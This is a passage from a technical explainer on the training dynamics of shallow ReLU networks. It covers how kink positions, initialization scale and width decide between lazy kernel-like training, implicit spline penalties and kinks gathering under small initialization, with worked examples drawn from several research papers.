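where ν(x) is the kink density at x times the average w² of the units with kinks there. Bending is cheap where there are many kinks, because many units share the work and the squares of small numbers are very small.

The cubic pieces come from the output weights. If every w is 1, the final output weight of a unit with its kink at β is a sum of terms αₙ(xₙ − β)₊, one for each training point. This sum is linear in β between neighbouring training points. If the kinks are evenly spread, f″ is also linear there, so f is cubic. The function still consists of straight pieces, but with a thousand kinks across the data, each kink contributes only about a thousandth of the total change in slope.

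Williams and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019, in which uniformly distributed biases give the cubic spline. They also fitted ten points from a square wave by training only the output weights, and the function approached the spline as they added units. Their ν is the kink density alone. Jin and Montúfar mention an error in that formula, apparently a factor of w² lost in a change of variables. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* derives the cubic spline for evenly spaced kinks by minimising the sum of squared slope changes, which is the same thing only if all input weights have the same size.

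Jin and Montúfar prove that when all the layers are trained, the network's output over the range of the data ends up within order 1/√m of the curve that minimises the penalty. This result has two qualifications, which I explain below.

Stopping training early gives a smoother curve that misses the data slightly. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2019) shows that, in the random-feature model, early-stopped gradient descent corresponds to a smoothing spline, which trades squared error against curvature. In Jin and Montúfar's version, the weight on curvature is roughly one over the training time, so the network fits the broad shape of the data before the sharp turns.

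### Common initialisations

For independent Gaussian weights and biases with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b, Jin and Montúfar work out

ν(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²)

This falls off as 1/x⁴, whereas the kink density falls off only as 1/x². They differ because distant units have small input weights and so need large output weights to bend the function. At three scale units from the origin (3σ_b/σ_w), the kink density is a tenth of its value at the centre, and the same curvature is penalised a hundred times as heavily.

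If the weights and biases are uniform instead, ν is constant over the same central range where the kink density is constant. If the data lie within that range, the result is the natural cubic spline. Other starting distributions can produce almost any other penalty, so someone who knew in advance where the target bends sharply could put more kinks there.

To see what the density does, take three training points spaced 2 apart with targets 0, 1 and 0. We let the function include any straight line free of charge. The minimiser then has

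f″(x) = −c ν(x) T(x)

where T is a tent that rises from 0 at the outer points to 1 at the middle one, and the constant c is 1 divided by ∫ νT². For even kinks set ν = 1, and for centre-heavy kinks set ν = 1/(1 + x²)², which is the Gaussian case with σ_w = σ_b up to a constant. Here are the predictions halfway between neighbouring training points, where straight lines would give 0.5:

| Training points | Kinks | Left half | Right half |
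|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, 2 | even | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −2, 0, 2 | centre-heavy | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2, 4, 6 | even | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2, 4, 6 | centre-heavy | 0.89 | 0.58 |

When the kinks are evenly spread, the curve keeps its shape wherever the data lie. When they are concentrated near the centre, the curve for data around 0 bends more sharply at its peak and is straighter on its flanks. Moving the same data to 4 makes the curve lopsided, though nothing in the data accounts for the asymmetry. Because ν is about 55 times larger at x = 2 than at x = 6, the curve bends mostly on the left. It rises steeply, peaks a little before x = 4 and comes down almost straight.

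The limiting curve depends only on how ν varies across the data. If the data were at 100, 102 and 104, the density would again be nearly constant across them, and the curve would be close to the one for evenly spread kinks. However, only about one kink in 8,000 falls between 100 and 104, so the limit would describe only an enormous network.

### The starting function and the straight line

The first qualification is that the penalty applies to the curvature of the *change* in the function, f″ − f₀″, where f₀ is the function the network computes before training. If f₀ is not zero, its roughness stays in the final function. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* compares ordinary starting weights with deliberately "spiky" ones. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the spiky one predicted new data much worse. Creating the units in pairs that cancel at the start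 avoids the problem.

The second is that f″ is zero for a straight line, so adding a line to f does not change the penalty, but a network has to build that line out of ReLUs, which requires some change in its weights. Jin and Montúfar therefore first subtract a suitable line from the targets. They know that the right line exists, but finding it means solving the whole problem, so in practice they often skip this step and see little difference. In one test they took five points with targets alternating between 1.5 and 0.5 and added 10x + 10 to all of them. The gap between the network and the predicted spline then stopped shrinking at about 1,280 units, so for those data the spline was slightly the wrong limit.

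Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, remove the adjustment. They use the identity (z)₊ = |z|/2 + z/2, which splits each unit into a symmetric part that bends and a part that is just a line. The bending parts give the curvature penalty as before. The lines add two more terms for input weights of ±1:

- the square of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right, which favours opposite slopes at the two ends
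- a term that, for biases within a bounded range, favours a U shape when the function lies mostly above zero and an upside-down U when it lies below

Adding 5 to every target moves a natural cubic spline up by 5 without changing its shape, but it changes the shape of the network's function. The output bias could in principle supply the constant, but it hardly moves because it is one of thousands of parameters with the same small learning rate. Liang and Montúfar trained networks on the same data shifted to five different heights and got visibly different curves, which matched the natural spline only for particular data. They note that several earlier papers, including those by Williams and colleagues and by Sahs and colleagues, had overlooked this.

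I still think the spline result is essentially right. If the network has a direct connection from input to output that learns much faster than the other weights, the linear part of the function is effectively unpenalized, and the network learns the natural cubic spline. Without that connection, it learns a cubic spline that behaves somewhat differently at the ends.

### What the step features change

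So far, training has changed the function almost entirely through the output weights. Under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used for the NTK, the weights of both layers are of order 1 and a factor 1/√m multiplies the sum. The starting function can be exactly the same as before, but now both parts of the kernel matter, including the one from moving kinks, so training only the output weights no longer approximates training both layers. The kernel still freezes as the width grows, so Jin and Montúfar go too far when they write that this scaling leads to the adaptive regime.

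The combined effect of the many small jumps in the linearised function is clearest in bias-only training, as in Chaudhari and Moura's experiment. Suppose the network starts at zero, with evenly spread kinks. All right-facing kinks in one gap between training points have the same training points on their active side, so the same sum of residuals drives their bias updates throughout training. The same is true of the left-facing kinks. The jumps therefore have the same average height all along the gap, and they form a fine staircase whose overall slope can change only at a training point.

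In the wide limit, this network joins the training points with straight lines. The function looks exactly as if the kinks had gathered at the data, although a typical kink has moved by only about 1/√m. In the real network, each jump becomes a short ramp between a pair of kinks that have moved apart. Corners at the training points therefore don't show that the network has learned features, and one has to look at the kinks themselves to find out.

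When both layers train, f is a mixture of three parts. Williams and colleagues write the penalty as the smallest total over all ways to split f into these parts. As before, the total penalizes the curvature of the first part. It also penalizes the squared slope of the second, and the squared slope of the third after dividing it by x. Their formula multiplies the last two penalties by the average v². It should divide them by that average, because multiplying would penalize the step features least when small output weights make them weakest.

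The spacing of the data determines whether the smooth part or the steps dominate. A bump of height 1 and width h adds about 1/h³ to the total squared curvature but only about 1/h to the total squared slope, so fitting closely spaced points with different targets incurs a much smaller penalty with the steps. This agrees with *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which proves that the eigenvalues of the one-dimensional NTK fall as 1/j². That rate is typical of a penalty on slope; a penalty on curvature would give 1/j⁴. The paper also shows that a wide network trained to fit evenly spaced data exactly is essentially a linear interpolation, so it reproduces any noise in the targets. With suitable early stopping, the network's error falls as n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for the class of functions the paper considers.

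Lazy training can thus produce either a smooth spline or a nearly straight-line interpolation, depending on which layer learns. Both penalties involve squares, whereas theories of feature learning usually penalize the absolute curvature ∫|f″|.

### Several inputs

When the network has several inputs, its kinks are hyperplanes and the function can bend in many directions at once. Instead of taking the second derivative, Jin and Montúfar apply a power of the Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives along all the axes, and then integrate over a hyperplane. The result is the amount of bending the units on that hyperplane have to supply. The penalty is again the square of this amount divided by ν, which now depends on the hyperplane's direction and its distance from the origin.

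The solution is simple in one case. Draw the input weights uniformly from the unit sphere and the biases uniformly from a range that reaches at least as far as the most distant training point. Then, for suitably adjusted targets, the trained network approaches

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ λₙ‖x − xₙ‖³ + a straight-line term

where the coefficients λₙ add up to zero, and so do the vectors λₙxₙ. This is called a polyharmonic spline, and with one input it is the natural cubic spline again. It has about as many free coefficients as there are training points, however many units the network has.

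With Gaussian weights, the preference for the centre gets stronger as inputs are added. For fixed variances, ν falls off as 1/x^(d + 3), where x is the hyperplane's distance from the centre and d is the number of inputs. This gives the earlier 1/x⁴ for one input and 1/x¹³ for ten.

### Lazy training without a fixed kernel

Researchers often use "lazy" and "kernel regime" as synonyms, which is harmless for ordinary gradient flow in wide networks. Liang and Montúfar show that the two are not always equivalent under mirror flow, a generalisation of gradient flow in which a parameter's learning rate may depend on its value. They choose a convex function φ, called a potential, and divide each parameter's gradient by the second derivative of φ, evaluated at the distance the parameter has moved. When φ(x) = x², the second derivative is constant and mirror flow reduces to ordinary gradient flow.

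For other potentials, using mirror flow instead of gradient flow usually has no effect in a wide network. No parameter moves further than about 1/√m, and over such a short distance the second derivative of φ is nearly constant. Liang and Montúfar prove that mirror flow then ends at the same function as gradient flow.

They therefore multiply the distance by m before putting it into φ. The parameters now move by at most order 1/m, so the kinks barely move when m is large. But m times that distance is of order 1, so the learning rates vary substantially during training. Because the kernel contains these learning rates, it can change even though the hidden units barely do.

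This affects which function the network learns. For units that compute |wx + b| instead of a ReLU, and with φ normalised so that φ and its slope are zero at the origin, the change h that training makes to the function minimises

∫ φ( h″(x) / 2p(x) ) p(x) dx

where p is again the density of starting kinks. The density still determines where bending is cheap, and the potential determines how the price rises with the amount. With φ(x) = x² the price is the familiar square. With φ(x) = x⁴ + x² large curvatures become disproportionately expensive, and in an experiment with 4,860 units the network spread its bending more evenly along the curve. No kernel method behaves like this. Starting from zero, a kernel method doubles its function when one doubles all the targets, but here the doubled function would in general no longer be the cheapest one that fits.

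The proof requires φ to contain a large enough multiple of x², though the formula matched experiments with a multiple as small as 1. No such formula exists yet for ReLU units, because the bending parts and the straight lines no longer separate.

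## The case that kinks move and gather

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained a network with 200 hidden units on five points, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with targets 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With large starting weights, the trained function strayed from straight lines between the points. They multiplied the same random starting weights by smaller and smaller factors, and at factors of 0.1 and below, the trained function joined the points with straight lines.

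A lazy network can also join its training points with straight lines, so the shape of the function is weak evidence that the kinks moved. But Maennel and colleagues also tracked the kinks themselves. When training started from small weights, the kinks moved and lined up with one another at a few places while the loss stayed roughly constant. The loss fell only afterward. In one run, the kinks gathered at the training points. When the training data came from a W-shaped function, they gathered at the bends of the W, regardless of the number of training points.

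### Why the kinks move before the loss falls

A hidden unit has an input weight w and a bias b, so we can draw it as the point (w, b) in a plane. Each training point x divides this plane along the line wx + b = 0. Units on one side of the line are on at x, and units on the other side are off. K training points give K lines through the origin, which cut the plane into 2K wedges that Maennel and colleagues call sectors. All units in a sector are on at the same training points.

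As before, write **w** for (w, b) and **x** for (x, 1). The equations of gradient flow become

d**w**/dt = v**D**

dv/dt = **w**·**D**

where **D** = −Σ r**x**, summed over the training points at which the unit is on. While all weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero and each residual r is just −y. So **D** = Σ y**x**, a fixed vector for each sector that depends only on the data.

A unit with positive v turns toward the **D** of its sector. If **D** lies inside the sector, the unit settles in that direction and its kink comes to rest at −Σy/Σyx, with both sums over the points where the unit is on. If **D** lies outside, the unit reaches the edge of the sector, and its kink reaches a training point. The unit may then cross into the next sector and turn toward a different **D**. If the vectors on both sides push it back to the edge, it may instead get stuck there, with its kink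 on the training point. Units with negative v do the same with −**D** in place of **D**.

Another way to put this is that a unit with direction **u** and positive v rotates so as to increase

G(**u**) = Σ y(**u**·**x**)₊

which measures how well its output matches the targets. A unit with negative v rotates so as to decrease G. This function has only a few peaks and troughs, and their positions don't depend on the network, so a thousand units end up in the same few directions as fifty would.

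The kinks move first because turning takes much less time than growing. Shrinking all the weights together doesn't slow a kink, since its position depends only on the ratio v/w. The weights grow roughly like e^(|**D**|t) once they have aligned with **D**, so starting from size λ, they take a time of about ln(1/λ)/|**D**| to reach a size of about 1. This time gets longer as λ shrinks. At size 10⁻⁶ a unit contributes only about 10⁻¹² to the function, so the loss is flat while the kinks move. Exponential growth also separates the groups. If two groups start at 10⁻⁶ and grow at rates 3 and 1, the slower one has only reached 10⁻⁴ when the faster one reaches 1.

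Maennel and colleagues conclude that for almost all starting directions, the trained function approaches one of finitely many functions as the starting scale goes to zero. These functions depend on the data but not on the network's width. For K training points on a line, they find at most 2K + 1 kinks. They also show that a network can reach every one of these functions by adding one tiny unit at a time and training to convergence after each addition. Both theorems assume infinitely small starting weights and steps, and they acknowledge that the last part of the proof is informal.

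With infinitely small initial weights, the network also cannot fit some data. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and all targets are positive, G has a single peak, in the sector where the unit is on for every input. The whole network then behaves like one unit and cannot fit a curve. Maennel and colleagues argue that if the initial weights are small but not infinitely small, some units remain in the other sectors and can grow later. They tested this explanation with a greedy algorithm that trains only a few units and keeps adding whichever one lowers the loss most. On MNIST, the algorithm did about as well as ordinary training when there were many examples, and clearly worse when there were few.

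### A kink at a training point

The velocity formula shows how a training point affects a kink that reaches it. Suppose a unit has positive v, so it bends the function upward, and the prediction at the training point is too high. While the unit is on at that point, the error there pushes the kink in the direction that switches the unit off. Once the unit is off, that push stops. If the errors at the other points then push the kink back, the kink can't leave the training point, which is therefore an attractor.

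If the prediction is too low, the error pushes the kink the other way, and only when the unit is on at that point. A kink on one side then moves away from the point. A kink on the other side may also move away, in which case the point is a repeller. Whether the prediction is too high or too low, the point may have too little influence to reverse the kink's direction, and the kink then passes it with a change of speed. For units that bend the function downward, the two cases are swapped. A training point can therefore trap a unit only if v and the residual there have the same sign.

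Take four training points at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2 with targets 3, −4, 1 and 1, and weights so small that the predictions are zero. The residuals are then −3, 4, −1 and −1. For a unit that bends the function upward and is on to the right of its kink, v/w is positive, and the kink at β moves as follows:

| Position of the kink | On at | Velocity divided by v/w | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | all four points | −1 | left |
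| −1 to 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 − 3β | right |
| 0 to 1 | 1, 2 | −2 − 3β | left |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | −1 − 2β | left |
| above 2 | none | 0 | none |

The point at −1 repels these kinks, the point at 0 attracts them, and they pass through the point at 1. All kinks that start between −1 and 2 therefore collect at 0, where the target is lowest. Kinks that start below −1 move left without limit. Their units keep the same w while b grows, so each becomes a constant that raises the whole function. Kinks above 2 never move.

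Upward-bending units that are active to the left of their kinks also collect at 0 if they start between −1 and 2. Downward-bending units move in the opposite directions to those in the table, so those active to the right of their kinks collect at −1 if they start below 0.

A trapped kink stays in place while its unit's weights grow. At β = 0 the bias is zero, and the equations reduce to dw/dt = 3v and dv/dt = 3w for units active to the right of the kink. Both weights grow like e^(3t), so the function bends more and more sharply at 0. With finite steps, the kink jumps back and forth across the training point by tiny amounts. Maennel and colleagues handle this by noting that the motion along the edge of a sector is the same on both sides, so gradient flow has a well-defined velocity there even though the gradient does not exist.

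### When the residuals change

One objection is that the table describes only a single instant. The residuals change as the network learns, so an attractor could turn into a repeller before the kinks reach it.

In the example, some of the traps last and some don't. The upward-bending units on the right of 0 stay trapped as long as the residuals at 1 and 2 add up to less than zero and those at 0, 1 and 2 add up to more than zero. These sums start at −2 and 2. The units then grow until the function has a slope of 0.6 to the right of 0, the best slope for a straight line from the origin. The residuals at 1 and 2 are now −0.4 and 0.2, so the sums are −0.2 and 3.8, and the trap narrowly holds. Meanwhile, the units on the left of 0 have fitted the target at −1 exactly. The residual there is zero, which removes the attraction that held the downward-bending kinks at −1, so they move left.

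The objection has a good answer while the weights remain small, because the residuals change only if the output does. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove this for starting weights of a definite, nonzero size. All weights start at scale λ/√m, and the early phase lasts ε ln(1/λ)/D_max, where D_max is the length of the longest **D** and ε is any constant below 1/3. During this phase, the network's output at the training points is at most of order λ^(2−4ε). By the end, each unit covered by the theorem either points almost exactly in one of the few resting directions or is off at every training point.

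The theorem has four assumptions:

- The data are generic, with no exact coincidences among the training points.
- G has no saddle points, which is always true for a single input with a bias.
- Each output weight starts at least as large as its unit's input weights and bias together, |v| ≥ √(w² + b²), which fixes its sign for the whole of training.
- The unit doesn't start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, and if its weights ever reach zero, they stay there.

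A few units in a very wide network violate the last assumption, and they can take arbitrarily long to align. But the largest permitted λ depends only on the data and on how strictly one excludes such units, so it doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, apart from the 1/√m factor already in the scaling. Kinks can therefore gather in networks of any width, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that width alone keeps them in place.

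After this early phase, the objection applies again. The units grow, the residuals change, and the kinks may start moving elsewhere. Researchers have so far needed special data to follow the kinks to the end of training.

### Complete training for orthogonal data

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, follow gradient flow from start to finish when all the input vectors are orthogonal, so that errors at different points hardly interfere. Units with positive v that are on at all points with positive targets align with **D**₊, the sum of y**x** over those points divided by n, the number of training points. Units with negative v that are on at all points with negative targets align with −**D**₋, where **D**₋ is defined in the same way from the negative targets. The group with the longer vector grows first and fits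 its targets while the other group is still tiny, and then the other group grows.

They prove that the loss goes to zero. As the starting scale λ goes to zero, the trained weights approach a perfect fit with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, even though training does not penalise large weights. This solution is equivalent to a network with just two hidden units.

Besides orthogonal inputs, the theorem requires nonzero targets, and the sum of the squared positive targets must differ from the sum of the squared negative ones. Each unit must start with |v| equal to the length of **w**, and λ must be small enough, which roughly means shrinking exponentially with the number of training points. The network must also contain at least one unit of each of the two kinds just described. A random unit is on at k given orthogonal points with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the width also has to grow exponentially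 for this to be likely. Boursier and colleagues expect narrower networks to fit the data too, but with more than two kinks.

With a single input and a bias, two training points x and x′ are orthogonal only if xx′ = −1, so an orthogonal training set has at most two points. Boursier and colleagues used −0.5 and 2, with targets −1 and 1, and trained m = 60 hidden units from an initialization scale of 10⁻⁶/√m. According to the theory, the two kinks end up exactly at the training points, and each group of units fits the target at one point and has its kink at the other. Between the points the function is the straight line through them, and outside them it continues at half the slope. A single straight line would also fit the data, but it requires larger weights.

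The loss stayed flat for about 5,000 steps, fell when the first group grew, and stayed flat again until the second group grew at about step 11,000. Since **D**₊ is twice as long as **D**₋, the second group should take about twice as long to emerge, which is close to what happened.

Boursier and colleagues also trained the same width of 60 on five points on a line, starting from two very different scales. The theorem doesn't cover this case because five points on a line cannot be orthogonal. Starting at 10⁻⁴/√m, the units aligned early, and then two groups grew together until the loss reached a plateau. Unlike in the orthogonal case, the kinks kept moving while their units grew. After the plateau the loss fell to zero, and the final function had only a few kinks. Starting at 10/√m, the weights barely changed. The network reached zero loss much faster and learned a more complicated function,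 approximately the one given by kernel regression with the initial neural tangent kernel. Both runs used the same width and data, so the difference must come from the scale.

They also tried 75 random points in 150 dimensions, which are nearly orthogonal. Two clusters of units again formed and grew one after the other, but they spread out somewhat toward the end. The two main directions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the final hidden weights. They used initial weights of order 10⁻²⁰ in this run to make the plateau easy to see, but report similar final states from much larger initial weights.

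### Too few directions to fit the data

Alignment leaves a network with few directions, sometimes too few to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion prove this with three training points whose inputs are near −1, 0 and 1. The outer targets are about 1 and the middle one is slightly above 0. If the scale of the initial weights is below a threshold that depends only on the data, a network of any width converges to the least-squares straight line, which doesn't fit the points, although two hidden units are enough to fit them.

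Suppose the training points are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Every prediction starts too low, so no training point can trap an upward-bending kink. These kinks move past the training points until their units are active at all three, and then keep moving. Since Σyx = 0, the units turn into constants. Training raises this constant to 0.7, the average of the targets, and the residuals become −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3.

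An upward-bending unit with its kink at the middle point would now reduce the loss, but none are left. The remaining upward-bending units are either constant on the data or off at all three points. The downward-bending units still have tiny weights, and none of them can reduce the loss by growing, wherever its kink is, so training stops. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment on a similar dataset, the network was still on the straight line after two million steps.

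In lazy training, a wide enough network is guaranteed to fit any set of distinct training points perfectly, but here extra units make no difference because they all go to the same place. This also limits where earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach the lowest possible loss under mean-field scaling apply. Those proofs rely on units continuing to point in all directions during training. The units do so with a smooth activation function or infinitely many data points, but with ReLUs and finite data, they can align and leave some directions uncovered.

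The failure depends on the balance between the layers. Output weights that start smaller than their input weights can change sign during alignment. This supplies the missing upward-bending units, and the network fits the three points. But in another experiment with such a start, the network got stuck with the equivalent of five units on data that required eight. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that a medium starting scale may be the best compromise in practice, though it is the hardest to analyse.

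### Kinks added in stages

The plateaus in these runs occur near saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. One saddle is where all the weights are zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why wide networks have many more.

A narrow network trained until its gradient is zero may still have some error because it has too few units. Splitting one unit into several proportional copies makes the network wider without changing its function. The gradient is still zero, but the copies could now separate and reduce the error. So every such zero-gradient point of a narrow network is also one in the wider network, where it is usually a saddle.

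Zhang and colleagues also prove that two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional for the rest of training. The velocity formula gives their kinks the same speed, because the units have the same kink, are active at the same training points and have the same ratio v/w. While a hundred units form three proportional groups, the network can compute only what three units could.

These facts suggest that training from small weights adds kinks one at a time. The network approaches the best function with one kink, and the loss levels off. Another group of units slowly grows until a second kink appears and the loss drops, and then the process repeats. If so, training might end with about as many kinks as the data require.

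The theorems show that this route exists, but not that gradient descent takes it. Zhang and colleagues analyse how the weights leave a saddle only for units whose output is a linear or quadratic function of their weights. For ReLU networks, they show the stages in simulations. The orthogonal case is a rigorous ReLU example, but it has only one saddle after the initial one. The three-point network above is a counterexample to any simple rule, because it reaches the best function with one unit and never adds a second. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus because the units start far from proportional.

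### Random sampling

The results so far assume gradient flow, but networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from one or a few randomly chosen training examples. This randomness could in principle scatter the kinks again. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* that it does not scatter them in one simple setting.

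The target is a linear function of several Gaussian inputs, and the network has no biases, so every kink is a hyperplane through the origin that can only rotate. If the initial weights and the constant step size are small enough, SGD turns every unit until it points almost exactly along the target's slope or in the opposite direction, so the kinks all gather in one hyperplane. The units then grow until the network fits the target. In a run with 1,000 units, every unit was within 0.05 radians of its final direction from step 4,340 onward, and the loss on new data fell below 10⁻⁶ at step 6,440.

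A good fit doesn't require this outcome. With four or more units, infinitely many other arrangements compute exactly the same function, and SGD would stay at any of them if it started there. The gathered kinks don't show in the function, because a unit that bends it upward and an opposite unit that bends it downward cancel to give a straight line.

The starting weights still determine how much each unit contributes to the function, because units that start slightly larger or better aligned get a lasting advantage. Tsikouras and colleagues derive each unit's share from the square of |v| + **w**·**θ** at the start, where **θ** is the direction the unit will eventually take, scaled to length 1. In 20 runs at each of three widths, the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948.

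The theorem assumes that between a quarter and three quarters of the output weights are positive, that no unit starts more than 120° from its final direction, and that the training set is large enough. It includes no weight decay, and the randomness doesn't cause the movement either, because the proof groups the steps into long blocks in which the sampling noise averages out. The result is therefore another example of early alignment, under a more realistic algorithm, and doesn't cover what happens to the kinks after the network has fitted the data.

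### Weight decay and injected noise

Weight decay shrinks all parameters by a small proportion at every step. It doesn't move a kink directly, because the kink's position, −b/w, stays the same when w and b shrink by the same factor. But it has two indirect effects. Gradient flow alone conserves v² − w² − b², but if weight decay shrinks the parameters at rate c, this quantity decays like e^(−2ct). A unit whose kink barely moves at first, because its input weight is large and its output weight is tiny, therefore gradually loses that imbalance. Weight decay also keeps pulling the predictions away from the targets, so the residuals don't vanish and can keep moving the kinks.

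Weight decay also favours merging kinks. For given values of p = vw and q = vb, the sum v² + w² + b² is smallest when the layers are balanced, where it equals 2√(p² + q²). For example, two upward-bending units that are on to the right might each have p = 1, with kinks at 0.2 and 0.8 and no training point between them. At the training points, their combined output is the same as that of one unit with p = 2 and a kink at 0.5. The smallest possible sum is 4.60 for the two units and 4.47 for the single unit. The difference is small, but the single unit has the lower sum whenever two such kinks differ, so training with weight decay can lower its total loss by bringing them together.

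*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* proves that, after training, all hidden units with nonzero weights point in at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the division that leaves one group empty. With K points on a line, P is K, so 30 training points allow at most 59 directions. Because this limit is finite, an infinitely wide network ends up equivalent to a finite one. Each direction has a different pattern of which training points turn the unit on, turn it off, or lie exactly at its kink.

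Unlike the theorems on early alignment, this one needs neither small starting weights nor special data. In exchange, it assumes:

- mean-field scaling with the width going to infinity
- weight decay that stays positive
- extra Gaussian noise, which the algorithm adds to every step and whose strength then goes to zero
- convergence of the distribution of the weights in a fairly strong sense as the noise vanishes, which nobody has proved in general

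The analysis also uses a smoothed and bounded version of the ReLU and removes the smoothing at the end. The noise makes the final distribution of the weights unique, so it doesn't depend on where the kinks start. In Tsikouras and colleagues' setting, which has no added noise and stops after a finite time, the final weights still depend on the starting weights.

The theorem describes the state that the network approaches as training continues forever. It doesn't track individual kinks or give the time they take to gather, so it is consistent with kinks gathering early or drifting together long after the network has fitted the data. In a simulation with two inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the units either collapsed onto a few directions or shrank to almost nothing.

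For one-dimensional inputs, Shevchenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that the final function has at most three kinks between neighbouring training points. If there are three, two of them sit exactly on the training points. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* adds that at most two kinks can lie on or beyond the outermost training points, and if there are two, they sit on those points.

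However, the kinks can also end up away from the data. For two training points at −10 and 10 with the same target, they can end up only at −0.1 and 0.1. A unit that is on only at x = 10 produces the most output there for its size when **w** points along (10, 1), which puts its kink at −0.1, near the midpoint between the training points.

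## The case that scale, not width, decides

Boursier and colleagues made the kinks of a network with 60 hidden units either gather or stay in place by changing only the size of the starting weights. Chizat and colleagues offer a general reason. Any model that depends smoothly on its parameters trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. The model doesn't have to be wide, or even a neural network.

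Suppose the output has to change by 1 and the multiplier is 100. The model's output before scaling then has to change by only 0.01, which a small change in the parameters can achieve. Any smooth function is nearly linear over such a short distance, so the linear approximation still holds when training ends.

### A criterion for lazy training

A gradient step lowers the loss and changes the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters. The linearisation keeps those derivatives at their starting values, so training is lazy if most of the loss disappears before they change much. Chizat and colleagues quantify this by comparing the rates at which the loss and the derivatives change.

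Let D be the size of the first derivatives, C the size of the second derivatives, and ‖r‖ the length of the residual vector. The gradient of the squared loss has a length of about D‖r‖, so a step of size η moves the parameters by ηD‖r‖. The loss, ½‖r‖², falls by about η(D‖r‖)², which is a fraction 2ηD² of it. The first derivatives change by at most C times the distance moved, a fraction ηC‖r‖ of their size. Dividing the relative change in the derivatives by the relative fall in the loss, and dropping the 2, gives

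**κ = C‖r‖ / D²**

Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. A constant a in front of the output multiplies both C and D, so κ becomes C‖r‖/(aD²), which shrinks as a grows if ‖r‖ stays bounded. If the output doesn't start near zero, a also multiplies the starting error, and κ no longer shrinks. Large starting weights also scale up the output of a shallow ReLU network, so they make training lazy if the units' outputs cancel at the start.

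A single unit is enough to see this. Let it start with w = 1, b = 0 and v = 0, let the only training point be x = 1 with target 1, and let a multiply the output. The gradient adds the same amount to w and b, and v² − w² − b² stays at −1, which together determine where training ends:

| a | κ at the start | final v | final position of the kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.099 | −0.0049 |
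| 100 | 0.014 | 0.010 | −0.00005 |

All three networks fit the point exactly. The kink of the last one has hardly moved, although its width is 1.

Chizat and colleagues also show the effect with 20 hidden units, two inputs and 15 training points, whose targets come from a network with three units. From small starting weights, the units turn toward the directions of those three. From large ones, they barely move, and the training loss gets close to zero either way. (They used the multiplier on image classifiers as well, with values up to ten million.)

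Their theorems show that if a model starts at zero and trains for a fixed time, its parameters move by at most order 1/a and its predictions stay within order 1/a of the linearised model's. To cover unlimited training time, the theorems require the multiplier a to exceed a threshold that grows as λ₀^(−3/2), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at the training points. If λ₀ is a hundred times smaller, the threshold is a thousand times larger. The theorems also assume smooth first derivatives, so they don't apply to a ReLU network once a kink crosses a training point. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a large κ doesn't prove that anything moves.

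### How far kinks move under three scalings

Width comes in through the sum over units. Write the network as

f(x) = a Σ v(wx + b)₊

and let all weights start at about size 1. The m random terms partly cancel, so the starting output is about a√m. D² adds up over the units to about a²m. C is only about a, because no two units share a parameter. With targets of size 1, κ is then at most about

(a√m + 1) · a / (a²m) = 1/√m + 1/(am)

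The 1/√m term comes from the network's random initial function, and initializing the units in cancelling pairs removes it. The rest depends on the product am. As m grows, the network becomes lazy if a stays constant or shrinks as 1/√m, but not necessarily if a shrinks as 1/m.

The velocity formula for a single kink leads to the same place and gives distances. With the factor a included, a kink moves at a speed of about a|v/w| while the errors are of size 1. The errors last for about one over the size of the kernel, which is about a²m(w² + v²). Multiplying speed by duration, we get a total movement of about

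**|v/w| / (am(w² + v²))**

A learning rate common to all parameters cancels, because it speeds up the kinks and shortens the errors equally.

| Set-up | a | w | v | Speed of a kink | Duration of the errors | Total movement | At m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output divided by √m | 1/√m | 1 | 1 | 1/√m | 1 | m^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| Standard weights, one learning rate | 1 | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1/m | m^(−3/2) | 0.000001 |
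| Mean-field scaling | 1/m | 1 | 1 | 1/m | m | order 1 | about 1 |

These orders of magnitude omit constants and apply to a typical unit, with a fixed set of training points and targets of size 1. Kinks move at the same speed at first with standard weights as with the output divided by √m. They stop much sooner with standard weights because the input weights are large, so training the output weights removes the errors m times as fast.

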